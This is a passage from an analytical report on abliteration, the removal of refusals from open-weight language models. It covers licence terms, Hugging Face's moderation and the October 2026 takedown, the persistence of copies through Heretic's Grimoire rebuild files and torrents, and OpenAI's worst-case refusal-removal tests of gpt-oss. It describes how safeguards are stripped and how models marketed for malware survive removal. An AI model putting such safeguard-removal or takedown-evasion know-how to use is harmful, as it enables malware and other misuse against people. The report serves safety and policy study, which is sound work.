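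The paper's figures do not support that description for the later years. Licences with acceptable use policies accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025, while the share for open-use licences was 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. The caption may refer to a longer period, since acceptable use policies were rare in 2020 and became common after the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted one in 2022. If so, the share for licences with these policies rose at first and then fell part of the way back. Gating did grow, from about 1% of downloads in 2023 to 3.6% in 2025.

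These numbers are weak evidence about abliteration. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text, and many of the other models have no refusals to remove. A licence can also have an acceptable use policy without banning the removal of safeguards, as Llama 3's did. The records end four months before NVIDIA dropped the guardrail clause, so they cannot show whether that change was part of a wider shift. Still, it is hard to argue from them that NVIDIA was moving against a strong trend.

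### Why the terms became looser

Competition is the most plausible general explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone received 14%. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and the Qwen models in Young's study use Apache 2.0. A company choosing between similar models may prefer the one whose terms its lawyers already know, especially if the other model's licence could end its rights automatically.

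NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it benefits when people run open-weight models, including its own, on its hardware, whether or not they remove the models' refusals. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron* identified Chinese models as Nemotron's main competition. It also quoted a warning from NVIDIA's annual report that American restrictions on Chinese open models could hurt the company's business. In December 2026, NVIDIA presented its newest open models as a way to advance American technology leadership.

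None of this directly ties competition to the guardrail clause. Pressure also came from outside China, as OpenAI had released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation said in *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models* that most providers of open models relied on MIT or Apache licences. NVIDIA's older terms were therefore unusual among open models.

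Users had also complained. The Reddit post about Nemotron 3 Super celebrated the end of NVIDIA's "rug-pull clauses", meaning terms that could take a model away from people who depended on it. Such complaints might explain why NVIDIA relicensed a model it had already released. They are less likely to explain why NVIDIA wrote the new licence, since it did so three months before Super came out, although people may have objected to earlier Nemotron models too. A single post is also weak evidence of how many users cared.

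When NVIDIA moved to OpenMDW in May 2026, Kari Briski, its vice president of generative AI, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that the licence would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". That is a believable reason for adopting a shared licence, given how many licences NVIDIA had accumulated. It explains less well why NVIDIA dropped the guardrail clause the previous December, when it was still adding licences of its own.

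NVIDIA probably dropped its ban on removing guardrails because it was replacing the whole licence with something close to Apache 2.0. The December licence also dropped the ethics terms, the branding rules and NVIDIA's power to revise the agreement. A less likely explanation is that NVIDIA considered the ban pointless because it could not stop people from abliterating models. The announcement does not mention refusals or guardrails, and if NVIDIA had mainly wanted to permit abliteration, it could have deleted only the ban.

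Google's motives are harder to judge, because neither the Gemma terms nor Apache 2.0 explains the change. Gemma competes for the same developers as Qwen and Nemotron, so competition could explain Google's decision too. Like NVIDIA, Google gave up all its custom restrictions at once by adopting a standard licence, and the rule on safety filters was only one of them.

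## What Hugging Face permits, labels and takes down

A model can comply with its licence and still break the rules of the website that hosts it. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the known abliterated models, has no specific rule against removing a model's refusals. It forbids content designed for hacking and reserves the right to remove almost anything. However, it relies largely on user reports and has left thousands of abliterated models online. In October 2026 it took down one that its publisher had promoted for cyberattacks, but it left similar models up and did not explain why it treated them differently.

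### What the content policy covers

Hugging Face's content policy, revised in June 2023, applies to everything people upload, including models, datasets and comments. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company called consent a core value and said it would step into disputes between users "only when necessary".

The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. Some ConductAtlas pages list the last update as 11 May 2026, but that appears to be when the service first saved the policy. It is unclear what Hugging Face changed in April 2025. Abliteration had been public for ten months by then, but the rules on malicious code and harmful content do not mention refusals or safety training.

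Four parts of the policy could affect an abliterated model:

| Part of the policy | What it covers | How it applies to an abliterated model |
|---|---|---|
| Security rule | Content designed for unauthorised access; content that attempts to generate malicious code | Probably a breach if the publisher built or promoted the model for hacking |
| Rule on sexual content | Sexual content that involves minors or that someone created without explicit consent | Applies more clearly to what people generate than to the model |
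| Duty before uploading | Steps to reduce the risk of child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material | Arguably a breach if the uploader took no precautions |
| Power over other content | New problems that arise as machine learning advances | Hugging Face may act without a specific rule |

According to the clause in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, Hugging Face staff who have reviewed a report may ask the uploader to change the content. They may also lower its visibility in rankings, add a warning label, restrict interactions with it, disable or remove it, or suspend or close the account. The company describes clear violations as "subject to immediate action" in a passage in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

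An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face by email or go to a certified body that settles disputes out of court. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's separate terms of service let it remove content at its sole discretion, so success is far from certain.

### Why removing refusals is not in itself a breach

The security rule depends mainly on purpose. The text in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". Abliteration makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, most of which have nothing to do with computers. Heretic's creator, Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model "into an answering machine". That description is fair because abliteration adds no hacking knowledge, though Weidmann has an interest in making the edit sound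 harmless. Stokel-Walker also concluded that removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for an attack.

The same rule covers content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", which is harder to interpret. A strict moderator could say that a capable model without refusals breaks the rule because it will write malware on request. But conventional models sometimes do this too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study that identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, found that a sample of them answered 89% of prompts about malware, compared with 30% for the conventional models it tested. If the ability to produce malicious code were enough to break the rule, Hugging Face would have to remove many mainstream models.

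The study takes the stricter view and treats uploading any uncensored model as a violation. This is hard to accept, because its most downloaded example of an uncensored model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral AI published without moderation mechanisms. Nobody had removed refusals from that model, and Hugging Face has plainly not treated its upload as a violation.

The uploader's duty to reduce risk is a better argument against abliterated models. Before uploading content, people must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Training a model to refuse such requests is one such step, and abliteration undoes it. In the same study's tests, a sample of abliterated models answered 68% of harmful prompts of all kinds, compared with 13% for the original models.

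This duty is still much narrower than a ban on removing refusals. It does not cover malware, fraud or weapons in general. Hugging Face does not appear to define "appropriate steps", so an uploader might argue that a warning or a login requirement was enough. The duty may not apply to most people, because ConductAtlas lists it as a clause for Australian users.

Hugging Face could ban abliterated models without changing these rules, because a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets it "moderate other types of Content" as machine learning creates new problems. It has not publicly used that power against abliterated models as a group. Labonne published the 2024 abliteration tutorial on Hugging Face, but hosting the tutorial does not imply that the company approves of the models people make with it.

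### What the warning label means

Some uncensored models carry the label "Not-For-All-Audiences". To view a labelled repository, visitors must click through a notice that it may contain harmful or sensitive material. Nobody checks their age or identity. ConductAtlas describes the click-through as a means of disclosure rather than a verified access control.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found the label on 1,916 of its 11,598 uncensored models, or 16.52%. The paper presents these as models that Hugging Face had flagged for violating its policy. That is probably wrong for many of them, because uploaders can add the label themselves in the metadata on a repository's page, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

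Hugging Face staff also use the label. One employee, davanstrien, opened a request titled *Add not-for-all-audiences tag* to add it to a user's repository, and the policy lists it as a possible sanction. The study did not separate labels set by uploaders from those set by staff, so the 16.52% does not measure how often Hugging Face moderates uncensored models. Even a label set by staff does not necessarily mean that the model broke a rule, since the label is meant to warn people about what they may see.

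The label may reflect sexual content more than the removal of refusals. The study found 3,446 models whose descriptions advertised erotic or otherwise explicit role-play and 2,411 that advertised sexual content, with some overlap. Only 413 advertised offensive cybersecurity. An uploader might well consider an erotic storytelling model unsuitable for some audiences but see no such problem with an abliterated coding assistant.

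The figure is also weak evidence about abliteration in particular. The researchers identified only 548 models as abliterated, while 8,647 were compressed versions of other uncensored models. Each compressed version has its own page and metadata, so it may lack a label that the original has. The sample dates from July 2025, before Heretic came out.

### What gating does

Gating restricts who can download a model, but anyone can still find its page. The uploader decides whether to gate a model and whether to approve people one at a time or automatically, as Young did with the altered OLMo models.

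A gate can therefore serve different purposes. A researcher might use one to limit a dangerous model to colleagues, while the publisher of an abliterated model might use one to make downloaders accept responsibility for what they do. Stokel-Walker found a gated abliterated model whose publisher claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The gate did not change how the model behaved, and anyone who accepted the conditions could presumably download it.

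Gating could be a useful middle course for Hugging Face between leaving a model freely available and removing it. Its policy does not list forced gating as a sanction, but the list is not exhaustive, so staff could probably ask an uploader to gate a model as a change to the content. Manually approving access requests would restrict access more than the warning label does, but only if the uploader rejected some of them. Someone who publishes a model because they object to restrictions has little reason to do that.

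### The takedown of October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with considerable hacking ability. The altered model's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reported the removal on 11 November in the newsletter Transformer. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed this model and not others.

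The name suggests a reason for the removal. The security rule requires evidence of what a model was designed to do, which an ordinary abliterated model lacks but a publisher supplies by saying that a model is for offensive use. If that was the reason, the removal would show that Hugging Face tolerates models without refusals until someone promotes them for attacks.

This explanation doesn't account for all the models that stayed online. It fits two from the same publisher, another abliterated GLM-5.3 behind a gate and an "unrestricted" version of a different model, because their names do not mention hacking. But Stokel-Walker found models from other publishers whose names or descriptions referred to offensive security. One was another version of GLM-5.3, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware, keyloggers (programs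 that record what a person types) and tools for guessing passwords. If the removed model broke the security rule, this one seems to have broken it at least as clearly.

Hugging Face could have had a defensible reason for treating them differently. "Offensive security" is also a legitimate profession, in which companies pay testers to attack their systems to find weaknesses. The rule forbids *unauthorised* access, so a model for such testers might comply with it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes companies that had uploaded whole series of uncensored models for offensive cybersecurity, and some of these models also ran in commercial products. But the removed model's name is also compatible with professional testing, and Hugging Face has not said that it relied on this distinction.

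A simpler explanation is that somebody reported one model and not the others. The 2025 study found that Hugging Face moderators acted on user reports and did not look for uncensored models themselves, so one model can be removed while a nearly identical one stays up because nobody reported it. The October removal fits this explanation, but there is no public record of a report. A change in the rules is less likely, since ConductAtlas found the same policy in place before and after the takedown.

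Hugging Face did not remove every model marketed as a hacking tool, although AI agents had attacked the company earlier in 2026, which might have made its staff less patient with such models. A policy against them would be easy to begin enforcing, because many publishers put the purpose in the model's name, where a simple search would find it.

### Deepfakes and models of real people

Hugging Face has a much more explicit rule on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people). ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* shows that it restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. If clear rules were enough to ensure consistent removals, Hugging Face should have removed tools for making these images.

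Evidence from July 2026 suggests that it had not. The research group AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces, a feature that lets people run AI programs in a web browser. Seven readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph when given a six-word prompt. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of moderating their outputs, and none moderated the prompts or images users supplied.

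AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, to see what people would request. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual and that nearly 7% of those involved a minor. Senator Margaret Hassan described these findings in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive and asked how many tools the company had removed (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the technical limits were. Whatever those limits are, the company can more easily supervise a tool people use on its website than a model they download.

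Hugging Face has treated models that imitate real people somewhat like abliterated models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that the company's policy did not explicitly forbid models that recreate a person's likeness. Hugging Face left the models up. Like an abliterated model, such a model makes abuse easier but does not contain abusive content, and it produces sexual images only if someone uses it to make them.

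Yet in late 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder personally removed one of them, citing another project's licence terms and the impersonation of someone without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden remained available.

The objection about consent seems to apply to Biden as much as to Xi. The licence might explain the difference if the Biden models did not depend on the same project. 404 Media also noted that Hugging Face had confirmed weeks earlier that China was blocking its site. The company may have been more careful about Xi for political reasons, but the timing is weak evidence, and the co-founder gave other reasons.

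These cases do not show a consistent threshold for removal. The deepfake tools stayed online despite an explicit rule, while Hugging Face removed the Xi models without an explicit rule against imitating someone's voice. A moderator could see the problem with the Xi models and the GLM-5.3 derivative without running them, because the Xi models imitated a recognisable person and the derivative had an offensive purpose in its name. But the problem was also visible in the Biden models and in several cyber models that stayed up, so a visible problem seems to make removal possible but not likely. Removal may depend more on whether anyone complains and who reviews the complaint.

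Hugging Face's emphasis on consent may also help explain why it has paid more attention to some harms than to others. In its 2023 announcement, the company applied consent to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. It can protect the first kind of consent with warning labels and the second by removing imitations. An abliterated language model does not depict anyone, and the people it might help harm are usually unknown when somebody uploads it, so consent gives moderators little guidance about whether to keep the model.

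### Why models are hard to moderate

Models are harder to moderate than photographs or comments, which a moderator can examine directly. A model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, and most of its harm depends on what later users request. Hugging Face similarly argued in its 2023 announcement that the risks of models need deeper analysis than those of static content. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who study technology regulation, wrote a paper on how Hugging Face, Civitai and other platforms deal with this problem. 404 Media covered the paper alongside the Xi removals.

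The number of models adds to the difficulty of testing them. In September 2026 the platform had more than 3 million, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* estimated that installing a language model takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, installing 3 million models one after another would take about 57 years, not including the time to test them. A thousand computers could install them in three weeks, and many of the models do not generate text, so a company with enough money could do the testing. It would still be expensive, and the results would need interpretation.

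But Hugging Face could find uncensored models without running every model. The same study describes a system that classifies models using their descriptions and the links between them, such as which model derived from which. The system correctly distinguished censored from uncensored models about 99% of the time on examples the researchers had already classified. The researchers then tested 84 of the models it had newly identified as uncensored, and all 84 were. The system would miss models whose publishers hide what they have done, but most publishers of abliterated models want people to find their models.

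The researchers recommended that platforms search for uncensored models instead of waiting for reports. They sent their findings to Hugging Face and five other platforms. Two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, expressed interest and committed to improving their services, but the paper does not mention a similar commitment from Hugging Face.

The main obstacle for Hugging Face is therefore deciding which uncensored models to remove, not detecting them. A ban on all of them would affect researchers who use abliterated models to study refusal, security workers who use them to analyse malware, and many other people who dislike being refused. A ban limited to models promoted for attacks would affect far fewer people, but publishers could avoid it by changing a model's name or description. The publisher whose model disappeared in October already had another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 on the site,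 without "offensive cyber" in its name.

The main weakness of judging a model by its advertised purpose is that two models with identical weights can do the same damage, even if only one has an incriminating title. Removing that one may still do some good, because it makes a hacking tool harder to find for people who don't know what else to search for. Removal also lets Hugging Face avoid an open association with cybercrime, but it does not restrict what the remaining models can do.

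### NVIDIA's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, though Stokel-Walker wrote as though it had already happened. The October takedown came between the agreement and the expected completion, and there is no sign that NVIDIA was involved in it.

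NVIDIA has not announced any changes to Hugging Face's content policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder". That promise seems to be about competition, since developers might worry that NVIDIA would favour its own models or chips. It does not commit NVIDIA to hosting every derivative that users upload. Huang also said that NVIDIA could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but gave no details. This might eventually include testing uploads.

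NVIDIA had dropped its own ban on disabling guardrails nine months before the agreement, which suggests that it would not rush to remove abliterated models. But NVIDIA does far more business with governments and large companies than Hugging Face does, and a crime committed with a model from its own website could embarrass it. Hugging Face's policy already allows it to remove abliterated models at its discretion, so a new owner could become much stricter without changing the policy.

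## What a takedown achieves once copies exist elsewhere

When Hugging Face takes down an abliterated model, compressed copies often stay online under other people's accounts. By March 2026, people had uploaded more than twice as many repackaged copies of uncensored models as originals. Removing one publisher therefore barely reduces the supply. Removing the few accounts that make most of the copies would reduce it more, but others could remake them from the originals. Heretic's creator has prepared for removals by making it possible to rebuild a deleted model from a tiny file. Nobody seems to have measured whether takedowns reduce the number of people who use these models.

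### How 10a Labs counted the copies

The most detailed figures come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords and their Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and collected all uploads by 15 prolific publishers. They found 17,727 repositories that might hold uncensored models. The study covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

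OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the repositories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. It classified 3,471 of the rest as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, and the others as merges and datasets. GPT-5 made a single pass, no human checked a sample of its decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. The totals are therefore approximate, and they cover every kind of uncensored model, not only abliterated ones.

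The average original had 2.4 copies, but a few publishers' models were copied far more often. Other people made about 1,800 copies of Huihui AI's 192 originals, more than nine for each. Everyone else's originals averaged just under two copies.

The people who remove refusals are mostly different from those who repackage the results. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 with a partly automated system and takes requests from the public. Another of the three, RichardErkhov, claims to belong to mradermacher's team, so the two accounts may be a single operation.

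### What removing an account would achieve

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Hugging Face could achieve by removing the most active accounts:

| Accounts removed | What would disappear | What would stay online |
|---|---|---|
| Huihui AI | 192 originals (5.5%) | About 1,800 copies made by others |
| The three largest repackagers | 4,205 copies (52%) | 3,959 copies, and the originals needed to remake the rest |
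| All four | 192 originals and 4,205 copies | Perhaps 870 copies of Huihui AI's models |

The last figure assumes that the three repackagers made the same share of the copies of Huihui AI's models as of everyone else's, but the study does not report whether they did.

In the months after Heretic's release, people published about 338 original uncensored models a month, up from 89 before. At that rate, new models would match the 192 lost originals in number in less than three weeks. The replacements might be less popular, since some of the best-known applications use Huihui AI's models.

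The compressed copies would probably take longer to replace. Compressing a model is routine work, but mradermacher built its collection over more than two years, and someone else would need the computers and the patience to do the same. Until then, many models would be available only in their full size, which ordinary computers often cannot run.

Removing whole accounts would also delete many harmless models. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models, of which GPT-5 identified only 364 as uncensored. Hugging Face could delete only those 364, but it would first have to decide that a compressed copy of an uncensored model breaks its rules.

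### The removal of Triangle104

Triangle104, one of the three large repackagers, made 936 of the copies, or 11%, and picked models whose names or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored". Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs collected its data. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* doesn't explain why. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint, or the user may have closed the account.

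The study treats the case as proof that takedowns fail, because the models "continue to persist as downstream copies", but it gives no figures to support this. The claim is plausible, since Triangle104 was copying other people's models and its removal did not remove the originals. But 10a Labs does not report how many of the 936 copies had an equivalent elsewhere, or whether their users found one.

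The number of copies seems to overstate how well a model is protected from removal. Triangle104's *Llama*, a list of its Llama-based uploads, included at least five versions of the same abliterated Llama 3.1 8B. Each was compressed slightly differently and had its own repository, so 10a Labs would have counted five copies, but all five would have disappeared with the account. A model's survival depends on how many separate accounts and websites hold it, and that number must be well below what 8,164 copies would suggest.

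A ban by another website is better evidence that users can rescue models. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. According to 404 Media, users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. These users had warning of the ban and another large website that would host the models, advantages that Triangle104's users may have lacked. It is unclear how many models nobody saved.

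### What Ollama, GitHub and ModelScope allow

Some copies are on Ollama, whose software can download and run a model with a single command. Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users from transmitting "harmful, offensive, or illegal content" but do not mention uncensored models. Ollama could interpret that phrase broadly enough to cover an abliterated model, and it may end a user's access for any reason with notice.

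Ollama has offered uncensored models openly. Its library includes Dolphin, a family of models by Eric Hartford, who also made the uncensored Wizard-Vicuna model of 2023. A developer who objected to an altered copy might have more success with a copyright complaint, because Ollama promises to remove infringing material and ban repeat offenders. But this depends on whether copyright covers model weights.

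GitHub bans projects that promote or support the use of AI to make sexual content involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project by its context, such as its settings, marketing, documentation and links, and the kind of help its maintainers give users. A general tool for removing refusals, such as Heretic, does not obviously break this rule, but it might if its documentation recommended making extremist propaganda.

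GitHub also hosts applications built on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects that used or recommended such a model, including chatbots, security tools and programs for processing documents. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of guardrails, which could include erotic stories. 10a Labs classed the other 75% as "ambiguous" and reported no category for harmless projects. The 25% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much harm these applications do.

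Most of the projects also seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, or seven each on average. Still, nine were dedicated malware generators, which seem to conflict with GitHub's separate ban on content that directly supports malware campaigns. GitHub may not have noticed them.

Much less is known about ModelScope, a Chinese model hub run by Alibaba. Weidmann, who goes by p-e-w on GitHub, wrote that a few people had uploaded Heretic models there by hand. The 10a Labs researchers did not search ModelScope, so there is no comparable count. It is also unclear whether ModelScope would tolerate these models if large numbers arrived from Hugging Face.

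### How Heretic's creator prepared for removals

In the post that declared the project "under attack", Weidmann rated how well each part of Heretic would survive a hostile host. The models, nearly all on Hugging Face, got the worst rating, and so did the chat community, which relied on GitHub and Discord. The source code got a slightly better one because there was a copy on Codeberg, although that copy was read-only.

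The project fixed the easier problems first. It opened a discussion space on Matrix, a chat network that no single company controls. It put Heretic's official releases on IPFS, a system in which many computers can hold the same file and users request it by a fingerprint of its contents. Each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, so supporters can easily keep a copy.

This is harder to do with models because they are so much larger. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 56 gigabytes, roughly 200,000 times as much as a Heretic release. So the project saved instructions for remaking a model instead of the model itself. Heretic 1.3 introduced these instructions on 5 May 2026, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026). The main aim at that point seems to have been to let other people check how a model was made.

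Version 1.4 turned the instructions into a backup system called Grimoire. AI-Radar's *Heretic Grimoire* explains that each set of instructions is a 9-kilobyte file that a publisher can upload with the model. A single command downloads all the public files to the user's computer. Weidmann said people had made 3,500 models with Heretic by May, and files for that many would fill about 32 megabytes. Some older models may not have a file.

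The file records the settings that Heretic found for a model, so rebuilding the model takes about a minute. AI-Radar reports that an application by Heretic contributor Vinay Umrethe had saved the instructions for ten models that later disappeared from Hugging Face, so users could remake all ten.

Grimoire's 9-kilobyte file of instructions cannot contain a model's weights, so the user still needs the developer's original. This is a minor obstacle while Alibaba, Google and others keep their original models online, and Hugging Face has no reason to remove them. But if a developer withdrew the original, the instructions would be useless to anyone who had not already downloaded that model.

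Other people are trying to preserve the weights themselves. The website Pirate Face offers models from Hugging Face as torrents, which let users download a file from one another instead of from a central server. It accepts models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, and its activity list includes a Qwen model made with Heretic. A torrent works only while somebody is sharing the file, although the site advertises torrents that "live forever". For several trending models, including a 765-gigabyte one from DeepSeek, the listing seems to show only one person sharing the file. If that person stopped and Hugging Face removed the model, the torrent would no longer work.

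Restrictive licences could make this kind of preservation harder. Pirate Face's rule excludes models under Meta's Llama licence, for example.

### Whether easy access matters

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* concludes that removing models at their source "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This is convincing if availability means that a copy exists somewhere. But a copy can be hard to find, and many people may not search for long.

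Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from a popular website offering everybody a model with the safeguards already removed. He called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested talking to the company about it.

The 10a Labs data partly supports Woodward. In mid-2024, developers were creating about 30 GitHub applications a month that used uncensored models, and by late 2025 the figure was 140 to 188. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic caused a surge in the number of models, and 10a Labs links the faster growth to improvements in Ollama. About 43% of the projects mention Ollama in their documentation, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, which is easy to install through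 Ollama, powers 30% of the projects. Many developers apparently choose a convenient model and ignore the thousands of others.

However, the study did not compare these projects with ordinary AI applications. Ollama is popular for running all kinds of models, so the increase may reflect more people building AI software. If Ollama removed Dolphin, developers who chose it for convenience might switch to another uncensored model.

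Compressed copies make the biggest difference to people with ordinary computers. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model shrinks from 56 gigabytes to 12 when compressed, small enough for a good laptop. Without a ready-made copy, a beginner would have to abliterate and compress the full model or settle for a smaller one. Heretic makes abliteration easy, but a beginner's computer may still not be powerful enough to process the full model.

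A takedown is likely to matter only if it removes most of the convenient options at once. Deleting one model achieves little, because anyone who searches Hugging Face for "abliterated" will find thousands more. If Hugging Face removed the largest repackagers and Ollama removed Dolphin, casual users would have a harder time, at least until new accounts replaced them, but someone with technical skill and a suitable computer would hardly be affected.

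The company Venice.ai runs uncensored models on its own computers and charges for access, so its customers don't need to download them. It commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford and also sells access to a model abliterated with Heretic. A takedown on Hugging Face would not affect a copy that Venice.ai already has. The Combating Terrorism Center has proposed legal obligations for companies that run models for others, which could cover services like this. Such a company is easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous uploaders, but regulation would not recall models it has already released. Other users had made 73 repackaged copies of Venice.ai's Dolphin model by March 2026.

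## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that its safeguards would be removed

Developers cannot recall altered copies of an open-weight model, but they can test before release how dangerous those copies would be. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of models it released on 5 August 2025. It built a version that refused almost nothing and was as good at biology and hacking as OpenAI could make it. OpenAI judged that even this version fell short of its danger threshold, and released the ordinary models. An abliterated copy appeared on Hugging Face the next day. At least one other developer has since run a similar test, but such a test supports release only if the model passes.

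### Two delays before release

OpenAI had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b*. It planned to release its next open-weight model in June 2025, but chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch for "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported, so safety was apparently not the reason for that delay.

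In July, about a week before the new launch date for gpt-oss, Altman announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The models came out two to three weeks later than planned.

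The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on many ordinary computers. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 license, which does not forbid removing refusals, and also published a usage policy. On its help page, OpenAI invites people to fine-tune or adapt the models.

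### Less biology in the training data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered harmful material out of the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a companion paper by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes the test of gpt-oss without its safeguards in more detail. It adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

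Abliteration cannot restore the missing knowledge, but halving the biology data seems to have had little effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This result is weak evidence about the filter, because o4-mini may have had it too. Experiments elsewhere suggest that more thorough filtering can work better.

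### How OpenAI built the worst-case version

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues saw a flaw in this approach, because an attacker can change the model before using it. They cited cases where people had already done so, including an abliterated DeepSeek model.

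OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on it. Such an attacker is far more capable than someone who runs Heretic on a laptop. OpenAI then played the attacker, using its best training methods on a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b.

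OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's refusals, using reinforcement learning rather than abliteration. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

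OpenAI then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology. The model practised on specialist questions and learned to search the web while it worked. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into published procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

OpenAI trained another copy to hack using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The copy had a command line, standard hacking tools and web access, but OpenAI blocked the sites that published solutions.

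OpenAI compared the results with its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

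### What the tests found

The worst-case model beat human experts on some biology tests but not on those closest to practical laboratory work:

| Biology test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above the first, not the second |
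| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median); 54% (a stricter baseline) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

Removing refusals made a large difference on the long questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. It rarely refused on the other biology tests because their questions were not openly malicious, and much of the improvement there came from web browsing.

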